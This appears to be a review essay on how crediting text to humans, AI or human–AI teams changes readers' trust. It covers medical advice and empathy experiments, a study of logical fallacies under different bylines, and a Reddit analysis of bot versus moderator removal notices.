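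Participants in the second study could also save a link to the platform that had supposedly produced the replies. About 19% did so under the human label, 19% under the AI label and 23% under the joint label. Neither the AI nor the joint figure differed significantly from the human one, though the study could have missed a true difference of about five percentage points. Saving the link was the only measure of what people did, but someone can save a link out of curiosity about a tool without following its advice.

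### Why adding a doctor did not remove the penalty

The joint label matters most in practice because many health services intend to use AI under a doctor's supervision. In the first study, ratings of reliability and empathy did not differ significantly between advice credited to a doctor using AI and advice credited to AI alone. The groups were large enough that the joint label is unlikely to have raised ratings by more than about a fifth of a standard deviation over the AI label.

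People reacted differently to headlines and fact-checks than to medical advice. Altay and Gilardi found that the penalty for AI-generated headlines disappeared when readers learned that AI had only assisted, and Zhang and colleagues found that crediting fact-checks to both a human and AI raised their perceived quality. The wording may be one reason. In their second study, Reis and colleagues described the joint source as an AI-supported chatbot whose replies a licensed doctor revised and supplemented, and readers may have pictured a busy doctor approving the AI's answers. Reis and colleagues also cite an experiment by Aoki in which people trusted a human and an AI working together significantly more when assured that humans would keep the final decision.

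People may trust a doctor less for using AI even when the doctor is clearly in charge. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2025), 1,276 American adults saw invented advertisements for family doctors. The advertisements were alike except that some mentioned the doctor used AI for administration, diagnosis or treatment. The table shows the average ratings out of five.

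| AI use mentioned | Competence | Trustworthiness | Empathy | Willingness to make an appointment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.85 | 3.88 | 4.00 | 3.61 |
| Administration | 3.71 | 3.66 | 3.80 | 3.32 |
| Diagnosis | 3.66 | 3.62 | 3.82 | 3.16 |
| Treatment | 3.58 | 3.61 | 3.72 | 3.15 |

Every mention of AI lowered every rating significantly, by 0.16 to 0.41 standard deviations. Ratings did not differ significantly among the three uses of AI.

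The result for administration is the most revealing because an AI that handles paperwork has no part in the medical advice, so doubts about its medical judgement can't explain why people thought less of the doctor. Participants may have taken any use of AI as a sign that the doctor would spend less time with patients. They may also have wondered why a family doctor would advertise using AI at all. Testing an advertisement that mentioned another new technology would help separate dislike of AI from dislike of doctors who advertise the technology they use.

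Reis and colleagues offer another explanation for the 2024 results, "uniqueness neglect", which is the belief that a machine treats patients as average cases and overlooks what is particular to each one. This belief would presumably matter most when people seek advice for themselves. Participants in both 2024 studies read replies to somebody else, so the experiments could have understated its effect.

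### When the label and the text vary separately

A service considering AI needs to know how patients react to both the AI's writing and its label. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) varied the writer and the label separately, using the crossed design that Mitrevska and colleagues applied to faces. They took health professionals' answers to 75 health questions from a public collection and had GPT-4 answer the same questions at similar length. They then labelled the answers as coming from human professionals or from AI, whether or not this was true.

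Sun and colleagues did this twice, in a laboratory with 40 people and in an online survey with 142. Participants rated each answer on 13 statements about the information, and the researchers averaged the ratings into a trust score out of five.

| Who wrote the answer | Label | Trust in the laboratory | Trust in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 3.67 | 4.01 |
| Human | AI | 3.56 | 3.76 |
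| AI | Human | 3.92 | 4.07 |
| AI | AI | 3.78 | 3.87 |

In the laboratory, the AI label cost 0.11 points on human-written answers (3.67 − 3.56) and 0.14 on AI-written ones (3.92 − 3.78). From the averages that Sun and colleagues report for each label, the overall label effect is:

3.80 − 3.67 = 0.13

The effect of who actually wrote the answer is:

3.85 − 3.62 = 0.23

The AI's writing raised trust by more than the AI label lowered it. The label's effect was about the same for both kinds of text. The difference of 0.03 points (0.14 − 0.11) is the interaction between label and source, and it was far from significant. Trust did not noticeably depend on whether the label was true.

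The survey found both effects in the same directions as the laboratory study, but the label's was larger. The AI label lowered scores by 0.22 points, while AI writing raised them by only 0.08. The laboratory result alone is therefore not enough to conclude that the writing matters more than the label.

For a service that labels honestly, only two rows of the table are possible, human answers labelled human and AI answers labelled AI. Without an interaction, the difference between them is simple:

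honest AI − honest human = gain from AI writing − cost of the AI label

In the laboratory, the service that disclosed its use of AI scored 0.11 points higher than the one with human writers (3.78 vs. 3.67), but in the survey it scored 0.14 points lower (3.87 vs. 4.01). A service that replaces human writers with AI and says so may therefore gain or lose trust, depending on how much better patients find the AI's writing. That will vary with the model and with the humans it replaces. The professionals in these studies had written general reference answers to questions such as what migraine is, and a doctor who knows the patient might do better.

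The trust score was probably more sensitive to the writing than to the label. At least three of its 13 statements were about how clear or readable the answer was, and Reis and colleagues found that labels hardly affect comprehensibility. Several participants praised AI for simple, well-structured language, which would raise these ratings whatever the label. More than 90% of the participants in both studies were under 35, and older patients could weigh the writing and the label differently.

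Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, used a similar design with an older and much larger group. They surveyed 1,455 people, with a median age of 57, from a patient panel at Duke University Health System in North Carolina. Nearly all the panel's members were past or current patients. Participants read replies to a request for a repeat prescription, a question about a side effect and a question about a possible cancer on a scan. Either doctors or GPT-3.5 had written each reply, which came with a notice crediting it to a human or to AI, or with no notice.

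Patients rated the AI's replies 0.30 points higher out of five than the human replies for satisfaction, and 0.43 points higher for feeling cared for. The AI label lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with the human label, and again there was no significant interaction between the label and who wrote the reply. Correctly labelled AI replies would therefore score about 0.17 points higher for satisfaction than correctly labelled human ones (0.30 minus 0.13). Patients may have preferred the AI's replies because they tended to be longer and more detailed.

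The seriousness of the topic did not significantly change the label's effect, although Cavalier and colleagues had expected patients to accept AI more readily for a prescription than for a possible cancer. Sun and colleagues also found that the label's effect did not differ between general information, symptoms and treatments. These results count against the idea that people object to AI mainly when the stakes are high, at least when the cases are invented. The Duke participants were mostly real patients, but the messages did not concern their own care.

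Leaving out the AI notice would raise patients' satisfaction only slightly. Patients were satisfied with 81% of replies that had no notice and 78% of those with an AI notice. They were about as satisfied with no notice as with a notice crediting a human, probably because they assumed that a doctor had written the reply. Cavalier and colleagues argue that patients have a right to know the source of information about their care, and such a small loss of satisfaction is a weak reason to withhold it.

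The researchers also asked patients to rank five ways of disclosing AI. The most popular, which a third put first, was "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools." This wording would mislead patients if the AI had drafted the whole message and Dr. T. had only approved it. The ranking shows only which wording patients liked, so an experiment would have to test whether it removes the penalty.

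In both studies, people had checked the AI's answers before participants saw them. A live service might not check every answer, and fluent writing could then lead users to trust wrong advice as readily as right advice.

### Does the advice matter more than the label?

Advice can also differ in whether it fits what patients already believe. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 1,502 Americans read advice to fictional patients about lowering cholesterol, chest discomfort and freezing eggs to preserve fertility. The researchers credited the same advice to a licensed nurse, a specially trained "AI nurse" or ChatGPT.

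In the cholesterol and chest cases, half the participants saw advice that matched common expectations, such as going to the emergency room for chest discomfort. The other half saw accurate but surprising advice, such as treating acid reflux because the circumstances made a heart attack unlikely.

Landrum and colleagues conclude that message design and the audience may influence acceptance more than the source label does. Their evidence for the message is mixed, because the label and the message affected credibility about equally. Each accounted for about 3% of the variation that the other factors left unexplained. On a five-point credibility scale, advice credited to the human nurse scored 3.53, compared with 3.13 for the AI nurse and 3.21 for ChatGPT. Intuitive advice scored 3.46 and counterintuitive advice 3.12.

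The message mattered more than the label when participants said whether the patient should take the advice. Its share was 5%, and the label's was 1%. People may think a nurse is a better source than a chatbot and still judge a recommendation mainly by whether it makes sense to them.

Surprising advice lost more credibility relative to intuitive advice in the chest case (0.48 points) than in the cholesterol case (0.20). The greater caution in the chest case is reasonable, since wrongly staying at home with a heart attack can be fatal. The penalty for AI did not differ significantly between the two cases, nor between intuitive and surprising advice. Correct advice is sometimes surprising, so a service can't always give intuitive advice, but it can explain its reasons.

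The evidence that the audience matters more than the label is weak. Landrum and colleagues estimated that the label accounted for about 6.5% of the variation in how competent a source seemed, more than all the personal characteristics they measured combined, including age, politics, education and experience with AI.

Landrum and colleagues measured medical scepticism with statements such as "I understand my health better than most doctors do". Scepticism was weakly correlated with rating the AI nurse as more competent (0.18) and the human nurse as less benevolent (−0.13). Molina and Sundar similarly found that people who distrust other humans put more trust in AI moderators. But scepticism was not linked to higher ratings for ChatGPT. Landrum and colleagues suggest that sceptics want medical expertise from outside the medical establishment, which only the AI nurse seemed to offer. They proposed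 this explanation after seeing an exploratory result, so it still needs a separate test.

Across all participants, the AI nurse's special training gave it no advantage over ChatGPT. Participants also did not see the AI sources as less politically biased than the human nurse on egg freezing, although the positive machine heuristic predicts that they would. However, most saw no political bias in any of the advice, so the AI sources could not have seemed much less biased than the nurse.

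### Is the penalty larger where feeling matters?

The medical studies show little sign that an AI label does more damage to a comforting message than to a factual one. We would expect that difference if people think that machines lack feeling. In the first experiment by Reis and colleagues, the AI label lowered ratings of empathy and reliability almost equally, and in the second it lowered ratings of reliability more. Landrum's participants rated the AI nurse below the human nurse by 0.58 standard deviations for competence and 0.50 for benevolence.

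But these comparisons use different ratings of the same text, and most of that text was practical information. A better test would vary how much feeling the message expresses. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) did this as part of nine studies with 6,282 people. Participants described one of their emotional experiences and received an AI-written reply labeled as coming from either a human or an AI. They rated replies with the human label as more empathic and supportive. *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, a student project, gives the gap in one of the early studies as 0.34 standard deviations, only slightly larger than the 0.27 for empathy in medical advice.

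Rubin and colleagues then had the AI emphasise different parts of empathy. Some replies showed an understanding of what the person felt, others shared the feeling, and others expressed concern and a wish to help. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, the label made almost no difference to how empathic the replies that showed understanding seemed, but replies that shared feelings or offered care seemed more empathic when labelled as human.

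The penalty therefore seems to depend on what the message claims. "It makes sense that the scan worries you" can be helpful whoever says it, while "I'm so sorry, and I'm here for you" loses much of its value if no person is behind it. This pattern fits the negative machine heuristic better than it fits a general dislike of AI. It also suggests that a medical chatbot would be penalized less for acknowledging a patient's fear than for claiming to share it.

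People may also rate a human's message lower if they suspect that AI helped write it. In Rubin's studies, participants who suspected this of a reply labelled human rated the reply as less empathic and supportive. The suspicion may have lowered their ratings, or they may have suspected AI because the reply felt cold. *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* found a similar pattern among licensed mental health clinicians, who could not tell an AI's psychological advice from an expert's but gave higher ratings to advice they believed an expert had written.

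A well-written AI message can make up for the negative effect of the AI label. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 64 patients rated answers to real medical questions without knowing the source. They gave ChatGPT 4.18 out of five for empathy and physicians 2.70. *AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) found that AI messages made recipients feel more heard than human messages did, but that the AI label reduced this effect. According to a summary in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, accurately labelled AI and human messages made people feel equally heard, so the AI's better writing offset the effect of its label.

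People may rate an AI's replies highly and still choose a human when they want comfort. Many of Rubin's participants preferred waiting for a human reply over getting an AI's immediately, and some chose to wait just so that a human would read what they had written, even if no one replied. Those who chose the AI mostly wanted a fast reply or were curious.

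## Flawed arguments under human, AI and mixed bylines

The advice in most of the medical experiments was sound, so participants risked little by trusting it more under a human label. When a text is wrong, the same preference can mislead readers. Nahar and colleagues tested this with logical fallacies, errors of reasoning that can make a weak argument look convincing. Readers can spot a fallacy without knowing the facts, so the experiment could measure how a label affects the accuracy of their judgement as well as their trust.

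### Thirty-two comments and one label

Each of the 505 participants read 32 comments on news stories about fairly neutral topics, such as culture and digital rights. Half the comments contained a fallacy. In one, the commenter argues that people in Nepal should stick to tradition if they want to stay alive, because their long-standing fear of snakes has saved many lives. Nahar and colleagues class this as an appeal to tradition, in which the age of a custom serves as evidence that it is right. Other comments offered a false choice between two options or drew a general conclusion from a few cases.

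Some participants saw each story with a fallacious comment and others saw it with a sound one, so the stories can't explain why people rated the two kinds of comment differently. Before they began, four of the five groups read a line such as "All comments are written by a human," while the fifth group read no such line.

Participants rated how logically accurate each comment was, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely), and how confident they were in that rating. After the last comment, they rated their trust in the commenter and gave an overall evaluation, based on adjectives such as "competent" and "friendly". The table shows the averages.

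| Label | Accuracy of sound comments | Accuracy of fallacious comments | Gap | Trust | Overall evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.87 | 2.40 | 1.47 | 2.83 | 3.11 |
| Human | 3.77 | 3.35 | 0.42 | 3.69 | 3.91 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.86 | 3.37 | 0.49 | 3.39 | 3.63 |
| AI with human assistance | 3.88 | 2.59 | 1.29 | 3.06 | 3.23 |
| AI | 3.81 | 2.53 | 1.28 | 2.93 | 3.15 |

People who saw no label rated sound comments 1.47 points higher than fallacious ones. This gap, which measures how well a group told the two apart, was only 0.42 points among people who saw the human label, almost entirely because they rated the fallacious comments higher. Ratings of sound comments did not differ significantly between any of the groups.

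The group that trusted the commenter most was the worst at telling good arguments from bad, and the group that trusted the commenter least was the best.

### Why the unlabelled group matters

People rated fallacious comments 3.35 under a human label, 2.53 under an AI label and 2.40 with no label. The human label therefore raised acceptance of bad arguments by 0.95 points compared with no label, and the true increase probably lies between 0.8 and 1.1. The AI label did not measurably lower acceptance. Ratings under it were 0.13 points higher than with no label, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Without the unlabelled group, the gap between the two labels would have suggested that the AI label made people harsher.

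Waddell's experiment had no unlabelled story, so the apparent penalty for crediting an algorithm could equally be a bonus for crediting a reporter.

It also makes the result harder to explain with HAII-TIME. The machine heuristic is a belief about machines, but the large change came when readers learned that a *human* had written the comments. Explaining that change requires a belief about people, such as that they mean what they say or have experience to draw on. Many participants said they preferred human comments for being authentic and reflecting lived experience.

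However, readers who see no label may still guess who wrote the text. The Duke patients, for instance, probably assumed that a doctor had written the unlabelled replies, while people reading anonymous comments in 2026 may assume that an AI wrote them. If the unlabelled group already suspected AI, the AI label would have added little information and had no effect, even if suspecting AI makes people more critical. Some participants described undisclosed sources as suspicious, which fits this explanation.

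An AI credit doesn't always make readers wary, either. According to The Debrief's *AI-generated content*, users of the social network X often ask its chatbot, Grok, to check posts and then treat its answers as authoritative. In a 2025 test by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism, Grok 3 gave wrong answers to 94% of questions about identifying news. The X users chose to consult a machine, whereas participants in the fallacy experiment judged comments they were shown.

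### Less scrutiny, or more charity?

Participants who saw either of the human-led labels ("human" or "human with AI assistance") spent about 25 minutes on the comments, compared with just over 28 for everyone else, a difference of about six seconds per comment. Nahar and colleagues take this as a sign that these participants relied more on mental shortcuts. They cite the heuristic-systematic model, a theory of persuasion in which people rely on cues such as a source's credibility when a task is hard or they have little motivation to think it through.

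The human label seems more likely to have made readers stop looking for faults, which would help only flawed comments, than to have made them give human authors extra credit. Extra credit should have raised the ratings of sound comments too, but those ratings didn't rise, even though their average was below 4 and left room for an increase.

The shorter time doesn't prove this, though. Working out what is wrong with an argument takes time, so people who missed the fallacies would have finished sooner however carefully they read. Comparing the time spent on sound comments alone would help show which explanation is right. If the label makes people read less carefully, they should be faster on those as well.

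Readers may also have noticed the flaws and forgiven them. People often argue loosely in comment sections, and some participants took illogical reasoning as a sign of a human author. Someone who thinks a neighbour wrote the snake comment may find it roughly sensible and give it a 3, but judge the same words more strictly if they are credited to an AI. Asking participants to name the error in each comment would separate those who forgave it from those who missed it.

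Only participants who saw no label were significantly less confident in their judgements of fallacious comments than of sound ones, and the difference was small (3.82 against 3.93). Under the human label, average confidence was 3.79 for fallacious comments and 3.78 for sound ones.

Nahar and colleagues also gave the same comments and labels to three language models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5). The label had almost no effect on the models' accuracy ratings. Differences between the models were much larger, both in how strict they were and in how well they separated sound comments from fallacious ones.

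### Trust may follow from the judgement

Participants rated their trust only after judging all 32 comments, so some of the difference in trust may be a result of the accuracy ratings rather than the reason readers accepted bad arguments under the human label. Someone who had found fault with half of the comments had good reason to trust the commenter less than someone who had found little fault. This doubt doesn't apply to the ratings of individual comments, which came first.

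PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* describes a study in which labels naming the author of policy messages made no significant difference to how persuasive or accurate people found the messages, although 92% of participants believed the label. This is compatible with the finding on flawed comments if the policy messages were reasonably well argued, since labels made no difference to the sound comments either. A direct test would put deliberately good and bad versions of the same policy argument under each label.

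### Who gets the main credit

Participants rated fallacious comments 0.78 points higher under "human with AI assistance" than under "AI with human assistance", although both labels name the same two contributors. The first label had almost exactly the same effect on these ratings as "human", and the second almost the same effect as "AI", so participants did not treat joint work as halfway between human and AI work.

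Participants' descriptions suggest that they credited the ideas to the human under the first label and to the AI under the second. One person in the first group called the comments "human opinions that have been lightly polished", while someone in the second wrote that "AI wrote something and a human gave feedback". Readers seem to have judged the reasoning by who they thought had done it, and they don't seem to have counted polishing the prose as reasoning.

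A single researcher sorted these answers into themes, and Nahar and colleagues present the analysis as exploratory. Its findings agree with *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), a study of 261 readers. In that study, disclosing that AI helped write a text generally made the writer seem less trustworthy, caring, competent and likable, but the damage depended on how visible human effort and agency remained.

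This may also explain some of the inconsistent results for hybrid sources, such as why joint fact-checkers showed a gain and a doctor working with AI did not. The doctor in Reis and colleagues' second experiment revised a chatbot's replies, which is much closer to "AI with human assistance".

The order of credit had a weaker effect on trust. "Human with AI assistance" scored 0.33 points higher than "AI with human assistance", a difference that was not quite significant. It also scored 0.40 points higher on overall evaluation, which was significant in the full sample. Only 67% of participants who saw "AI with human assistance" identified the label correctly at the end, compared with 86% to 88% for the other three labels, and some recalled it as "human with AI assistance". The accuracy ratings hardly changed when the researchers excluded everyone who had misremembered their label, so confusion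 between the labels doesn't account for the result.

The party named first in these labels was always the one in charge, so word order and role changed together. The label "AI-assisted human" would separate the two by naming the AI first while leaving the person in charge. It should have a similar effect to "human with AI assistance" if readers respond to the role, and to "AI" if they respond to the first word.

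### How far to trust the result

This is one experiment, and its main effect is unusually large. Across sound and fallacious comments together, those with the human label averaged about 0.39 points higher than those with the AI label, or 10% of the scale. In Waddell's study, a human byline raised the credibility of a news story by about 3% of the scale. Each group had only about 100 people, but each person rated 16 fallacious comments, so chance probably doesn't explain such a large difference, though the design may have enlarged it.

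Participants saw the label in an instruction just before they started, and it applied to every comment they read. Few readers of a real comment section would give the author's identity that much attention, and Waddell found a penalty only among people who had seen a similar instruction. Participants also knew that the study was about errors in reasoning, and half the comments contained one, which is probably a far higher share than most readers encounter. People who expect errors may search for them harder than usual when they have no label to reassure them.

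The extent of the participants' error is also less clear than the ratings suggest. The comments came from a collection that Yeh, Wan and Huang (2024) describe in *COCOLOFA*. They asked paid workers to write comments containing a particular fallacy, then hired two experts with doctorates in linguistics to check 237 of the comments. The experts often disagreed, mostly about whether a comment contained a fallacy at all. Their agreement averaged 0.47 across the categories, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

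The snake comment, for example, appeals to tradition, but it also gives a practical reason, that fear of snakes has saved lives, and a generous reader could accept that as an argument. The experts agreed least about hasty generalisations (0.21) and false dilemmas (0.27), which participants in the label experiment also rated as comparatively logical. Some of those participants may have had a defensible view of a borderline case, so a higher rating isn't always a mistake. Borderline cases can't explain the effect of the labels, though, because every group judged comments from the same sets.

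Finally, all the comments were written the same way, whatever their label. Workers drafted each one, asked GPT-4 for suggestions and typed the final version by hand. Yeh and colleagues found that the workers followed the suggestions completely in only 3% of comments. The experiment therefore can't show how people judge fallacies that an AI has written on its own, which might be smoother and harder to spot. Some participants who saw the AI label also suspected a human author because of typing errors or emotional language, so the label may have been less convincing than it would be on text an AI had written.

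"Human with AI assistance" was thus the only accurate label of the four, but readers were nearly a full point more accepting of fallacies under that label than with no label. A news site that labeled these comments accurately would have made its readers worse at judging them. Dropping the labels would hardly solve the problem, since 461 of the 505 participants ranked comments with no disclosed source as their least preferred kind. Nahar and colleagues suggest helping readers with the argument itself, such as by automatically warning them about possible errors in reasoning. Those warnings would also need a source label, and readers might judge the warnings by that label.

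## Reddit: what users did after 11.8 million removal notices

Unlike the people who judged flawed comments in an experiment, Reddit users whose posts are removed have something of their own at stake, and researchers can see what those users do next. Reddit consists of communities called subreddits, each with its own rules and volunteer moderators. In *Who, Why, and How*, Zhou, Young and colleagues analysed 11,795,036 removal notices that users received between 2021 and 2025. The notices came from bots, accounts shared by a team of moderators, or moderators' personal accounts.

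By Zhou and colleagues' measures, users behaved best after receiving a removal notice from a bot, which is surprising if people resent being judged by a machine. But the senders were not randomly assigned, and the researchers acknowledge that their data can't establish what caused the difference.

### Who sent the notices

The researchers sorted accounts by username, which is often a good clue, since Reddit's standard bot is called AutoModerator and the names of shared accounts usually end in "-ModTeam". But a moderator can also run a program from an account with an ordinary name, and Zhou and colleagues warn that they may have misclassified some accounts.

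Bots sent 86% of the notices, from only 967 accounts. Personal accounts sent 9% and team accounts 5%.

Most of these bots are probably much simpler than the AI moderators that participants imagined in experiments. AutoModerator is a program that moderators configure and rely on heavily, as Jhaver, Birman and colleagues (2019) describe in *Human-Machine Collaboration for Content Regulation*. A community might set it to remove every post from an account less than a week old. The Reddit data are therefore better evidence about automatic enforcement of simple rules than about an AI that interprets what a post means.

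Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2023) caution that findings about volunteers who remove posts by hand may not apply to automated moderation across a whole platform.

### Turning behaviour into scores

Zhou and colleagues gave users three scores between 0 and 1, for self-censorship, resistance and compliance.

The self-censorship score depends on how much less a user posts after the notice. Take a user with nine earlier posts and two later ones. The calculation adds one to the earlier count and takes the natural logarithm of the ratio:

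log ratio = ln(2 / (9 + 1)) = ln(0.2) = −1.61

A log ratio near zero means little change, and a negative one means fewer posts. An S-shaped curve then converts the log ratio into a score. Even a user who drops from nine posts to two scores about 0.42, which is below the halfway mark.

Many people post less for reasons that have nothing to do with moderation. For example, someone who asked a question and got an answer elsewhere may have no reason to come back. In the researchers' baseline data on user activity, log ratios average almost exactly zero, with a standard deviation of 1.02 and a roughly bell-shaped spread, so about 6% of them should be −1.61 or lower. The researchers interpret a fall in posting as "self-censorship", but the fall alone can't confirm that.

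The resistance score depends on how often moderators remove the user's posts. The printed formula contains what looks like a misprint. It gives the S-shaped curve a slope of 0.2, but the accompanying text and the reported median score of 0.000045 fit a slope of 20. With that slope and a midpoint of 0.5, a user with no further removals gets:

resistance = 1 / (1 + e^(20 × 0.5)) = 0.000045

This is exactly the reported median. With a slope of 0.2, the same user would score 0.475 and nobody could score lower.

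The steeper slope makes resistance almost a yes-or-no measure. A user who loses a third of their posts scores only about 0.03, while one who loses two-thirds scores about 0.97. A user who still breaks the rules occasionally therefore scores close to zero.

Compliance is high only when the other two scores are low. If moderators remove neither of the example user's later posts, that user's compliance is about 0.58. Because the compliance score combines the other two, it adds no new observation of what people did, and anything that distorts them also distorts it.

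### What the bots' lead consists of

Self-censorship averaged 0.085 lower after bot notices than after notices from team accounts, and 0.072 lower than after notices from personal accounts. Compliance was 0.078 higher after bot notices than after team-account notices, and 0.045 higher than after personal-account notices.

The sender made more difference to self-censorship than the kind of violation did. Across kinds of violation, average self-censorship ranged from 0.081 for formatting problems to 0.145 for harmful or illegal content. But when the paper's test statistics are converted into effect sizes, the sender accounts for only about 6% of the variation in users' ranking on self-censorship and 3% on compliance.

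Zhou and colleagues conclude that compliance depends mainly on whether the sender is human or automated, and that the two human kinds of account "converge at similar levels". Their figures only partly support this, because team accounts were 0.033 below personal accounts, not much less than the 0.045 gap between personal accounts and bots.

The figures also suggest that bots were no better at stopping people from breaking the rules. The three scores nearly add up to one (for harmful content, the averages were 0.145 for self-censorship, 0.097 for resistance and 0.765 for compliance). If bots and personal accounts had led to equal resistance, the bots' lead in compliance should have been about as large as their 0.072 lead in self-censorship, but it was only 0.045. The most likely reason is that users lost posts slightly more often after a bot's notice than after one from a named moderator.

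If so, the bots' advantage is that people kept posting, which would matter more to a community that wants to keep its members than to one that mainly wants fewer violations.

### Does an impersonal notice hurt less?

Zhou and colleagues attribute the bots' lead to an "impersonality advantage". They draw on reactance, the resentment people feel when someone restricts their freedom. On this account, users see a bot's notice as the routine application of a rule, but take a person's notice as a judgement of them. For example, a newcomer who learns from AutoModerator that a title needs a question mark can just fix it, but may feel told off if a moderator sends the same message.

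The explanation is plausible, but the results for team accounts don't fit it well. Users withdrew slightly more after a notice from a shared team account than after one from a moderator's own account. They should have reacted less badly to the team account, because its notices name no individual and so should feel less personal.

To explain this, Zhou and colleagues introduce a second idea, "institutional depersonalization". They argue that a team account seems neither clearly human nor clearly automated, so users give up because they feel nobody will hear an appeal. But it is hard to see why an appeal to a bot would seem more promising. The researchers use impersonality to explain both the best result and the worst one, but they did not measure how personal any of the notices felt. They acknowledge that they observed behaviour, not the psychology behind it.

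The bots' lead was modest for formatting violations and much larger for harmful or illegal content, which is partly why Zhou and colleagues proposed adding severity to HAII-TIME.

This pattern is hard to explain with the negative machine heuristic. Serious accusations often depend on context, so under that heuristic users should have minded bots more as the accusation became more serious. Shame may matter more than accuracy here, because being told by a person that you posted something harmful may be more humiliating than getting an automatic message.

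Bans could produce the same pattern without any psychological effect. A moderator who removes a harmful post may also ban its author, who can then no longer post in that community. Unless the analysis excluded banned users, their silence would count as self-censorship. Bans would also widen the gap most for serious violations, where moderators have the most reason to ban people.

### Bots handled different violations

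The senders dealt with very different cases. The table shows what share of each sender's notices fell into four of the researchers' categories.

| Sender | Account issues | Formatting or structure | Rule or scope violations | Harmful or illegal content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bots | 55% | 18% | 8% | 0.5% |
| Team accounts | 18% | 16% | 29% | 7% |
| Personal accounts | 15% | 14% | 26% | 4% |

"Account issues" means the account is too new, lacks verification or has too little karma, the score users earn from other people's votes. Such a removal is not a criticism of the post. The user can often solve the problem by waiting, and will then count as compliant without having learned or accepted anything.

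This difference in cases can't fully explain why self-censorship was higher after notices from bots. If only the category mattered, and not the sender, each sender's average would lie between the lowest category average (0.081) and the highest (0.145), so no two senders could differ by more than 0.064. The actual gaps were 0.085 and 0.072. This limit is slightly less firm because about a tenth of the bots' notices are missing from the breakdown by category.

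Zhou and colleagues also compared the senders within each category, and the bots led in all of them. This is the best evidence that the bots' overall lead isn't just due to their getting the easy violations.

The categories are broad, however. "Harmful or illegal content" includes malicious posts, sexual offences and copyright infringement. Copyright made up about a third of this category in the paper's list of removal reasons identified by keyword. If bots mostly caught copied material while moderators dealt with abuse, the two groups of users would differ greatly, even though their violations count as equally severe in the analysis.

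Even posts removed for the same offence can differ in how hard they are to judge. A keyword filter catches an explicit slur, but a person has to decide about an insult that avoids every banned word. Whoever wrote that insult can more easily feel that the removal was unfair.

Bots handle unclear cases too, though. *The Gray Area*, a 2026 study of disagreement among Reddit moderators, found that almost half of the disputed cases involved automated decisions, and that disputed cases were inherently harder to decide than undisputed ones. Difficulty could therefore have distorted the comparison in either direction, and we would need to measure the difficulty of each removal to know which.

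### Different users, communities and timing

Bots may also send notices to different kinds of users than human moderators do. Someone with a new account has few earlier posts and, if they stay, will probably post more as they settle in, which would make their self-censorship score low whoever sends the notice. Comparing notices within the "account issues" category removes some of this problem, but newcomers presumably make more formatting mistakes too. *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (2026) reviews earlier research and reports that the effects of the same intervention can also differ substantially between users and over time.

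Differences between communities could matter just as much. A strict history forum and a page for sharing memes attract different people, and may also divide the work between bots and moderators differently. The bots' lead was especially large for harmful content, where their notices came from 302 communities and those from personal accounts came from 1,032. These two groups of communities may have had little in common.

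It is hard to tell from the published totals how many communities used more than one kind of sender. Zhou and colleagues report 9,285,410 users and 61,261 communities, and each total is exactly the sum of the separate figures for bots, team accounts and personal accounts. They may have counted a community once for each kind of sender it used. Otherwise, no community used more than one kind, and every comparison of bots with people also compares different communities.

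Repeated counting is much more likely, since moderators commonly use AutoModerator alongside their own removals. If so, the data cover fewer users and communities than reported. The count of 50,689 team accounts in 1,559 communities also looks odd, because that is about 33 per community and a community normally has one.

Researchers can avoid differences between communities by studying a single one. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues, 2019) examined compliance after comment removals in ChangeMyView, a debating community whose moderators shared moderation data with the researchers. A single-community study could also test the effect of the sender. If moderators decided on removals as usual but randomly chose which account sent each notice, the cases handled by each account would be comparable on average.

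Bots and human moderators also differ in speed. A bot can remove a post within seconds, before anyone has seen it, while a moderator may remove it hours later, when the author is already in a conversation with people who replied. The author then loses more, and may post less afterwards for that reason.

People may take a removal harder when they have put more work into the post. Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019), in *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after a post of theirs was removed. Those who had spent longer writing it thought the removal less fair and were less inclined to post in the community again. A third of the users had spent less than a minute, and 8% had spent more than ten minutes. If people put more work into the posts that human moderators remove than into those that bots remove, bot removals will seem to bother users less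 than they would if the posts had taken equal work.

### Did users notice who had sent the notice?

The sender's identity can explain what users did only if they noticed it. Zhou and colleagues know which account sent each notice, but not what the recipient believed about the sender.

Users may not have read the removal notices or looked at the sender's name. In the survey by Jhaver, Appling and colleagues, about 42% of respondents hadn't realised that their post was gone until the researchers contacted them. Reddit did not automatically tell users about removals, and most communities chose not to. That figure can't apply directly to the later data, because every removal there came with a notice.

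Of the 360 respondents who had received an explanation, 51% thought it came from a bot, 20% thought it came from a human, and 29% weren't sure. So at least some of the users in Zhou and colleagues' data were probably unsure too. If the sender's identity works as a cue, its effect should be weaker among them.

Respondents' beliefs about the sender had no significant relationship with how fair they thought the removal was, or with how likely they said they were to post again. Both estimates were about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. Jhaver, Appling and colleagues, who had moderated Reddit communities themselves, suggest this is because moderators often paste in prepared text, so a notice from a person can read just like one from a bot.

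The survey could have missed a modest effect because only 72 people thought a human had written to them. The analysis also gave the three answers (human, bot and unsure) a single coefficient, as if they were steps on one scale. This could hide a difference between the "human" and "bot" groups if unsure users felt differently from both. Only 8.2% of the people invited took part, so the respondents may have been unusually annoyed or unusually willing to help.

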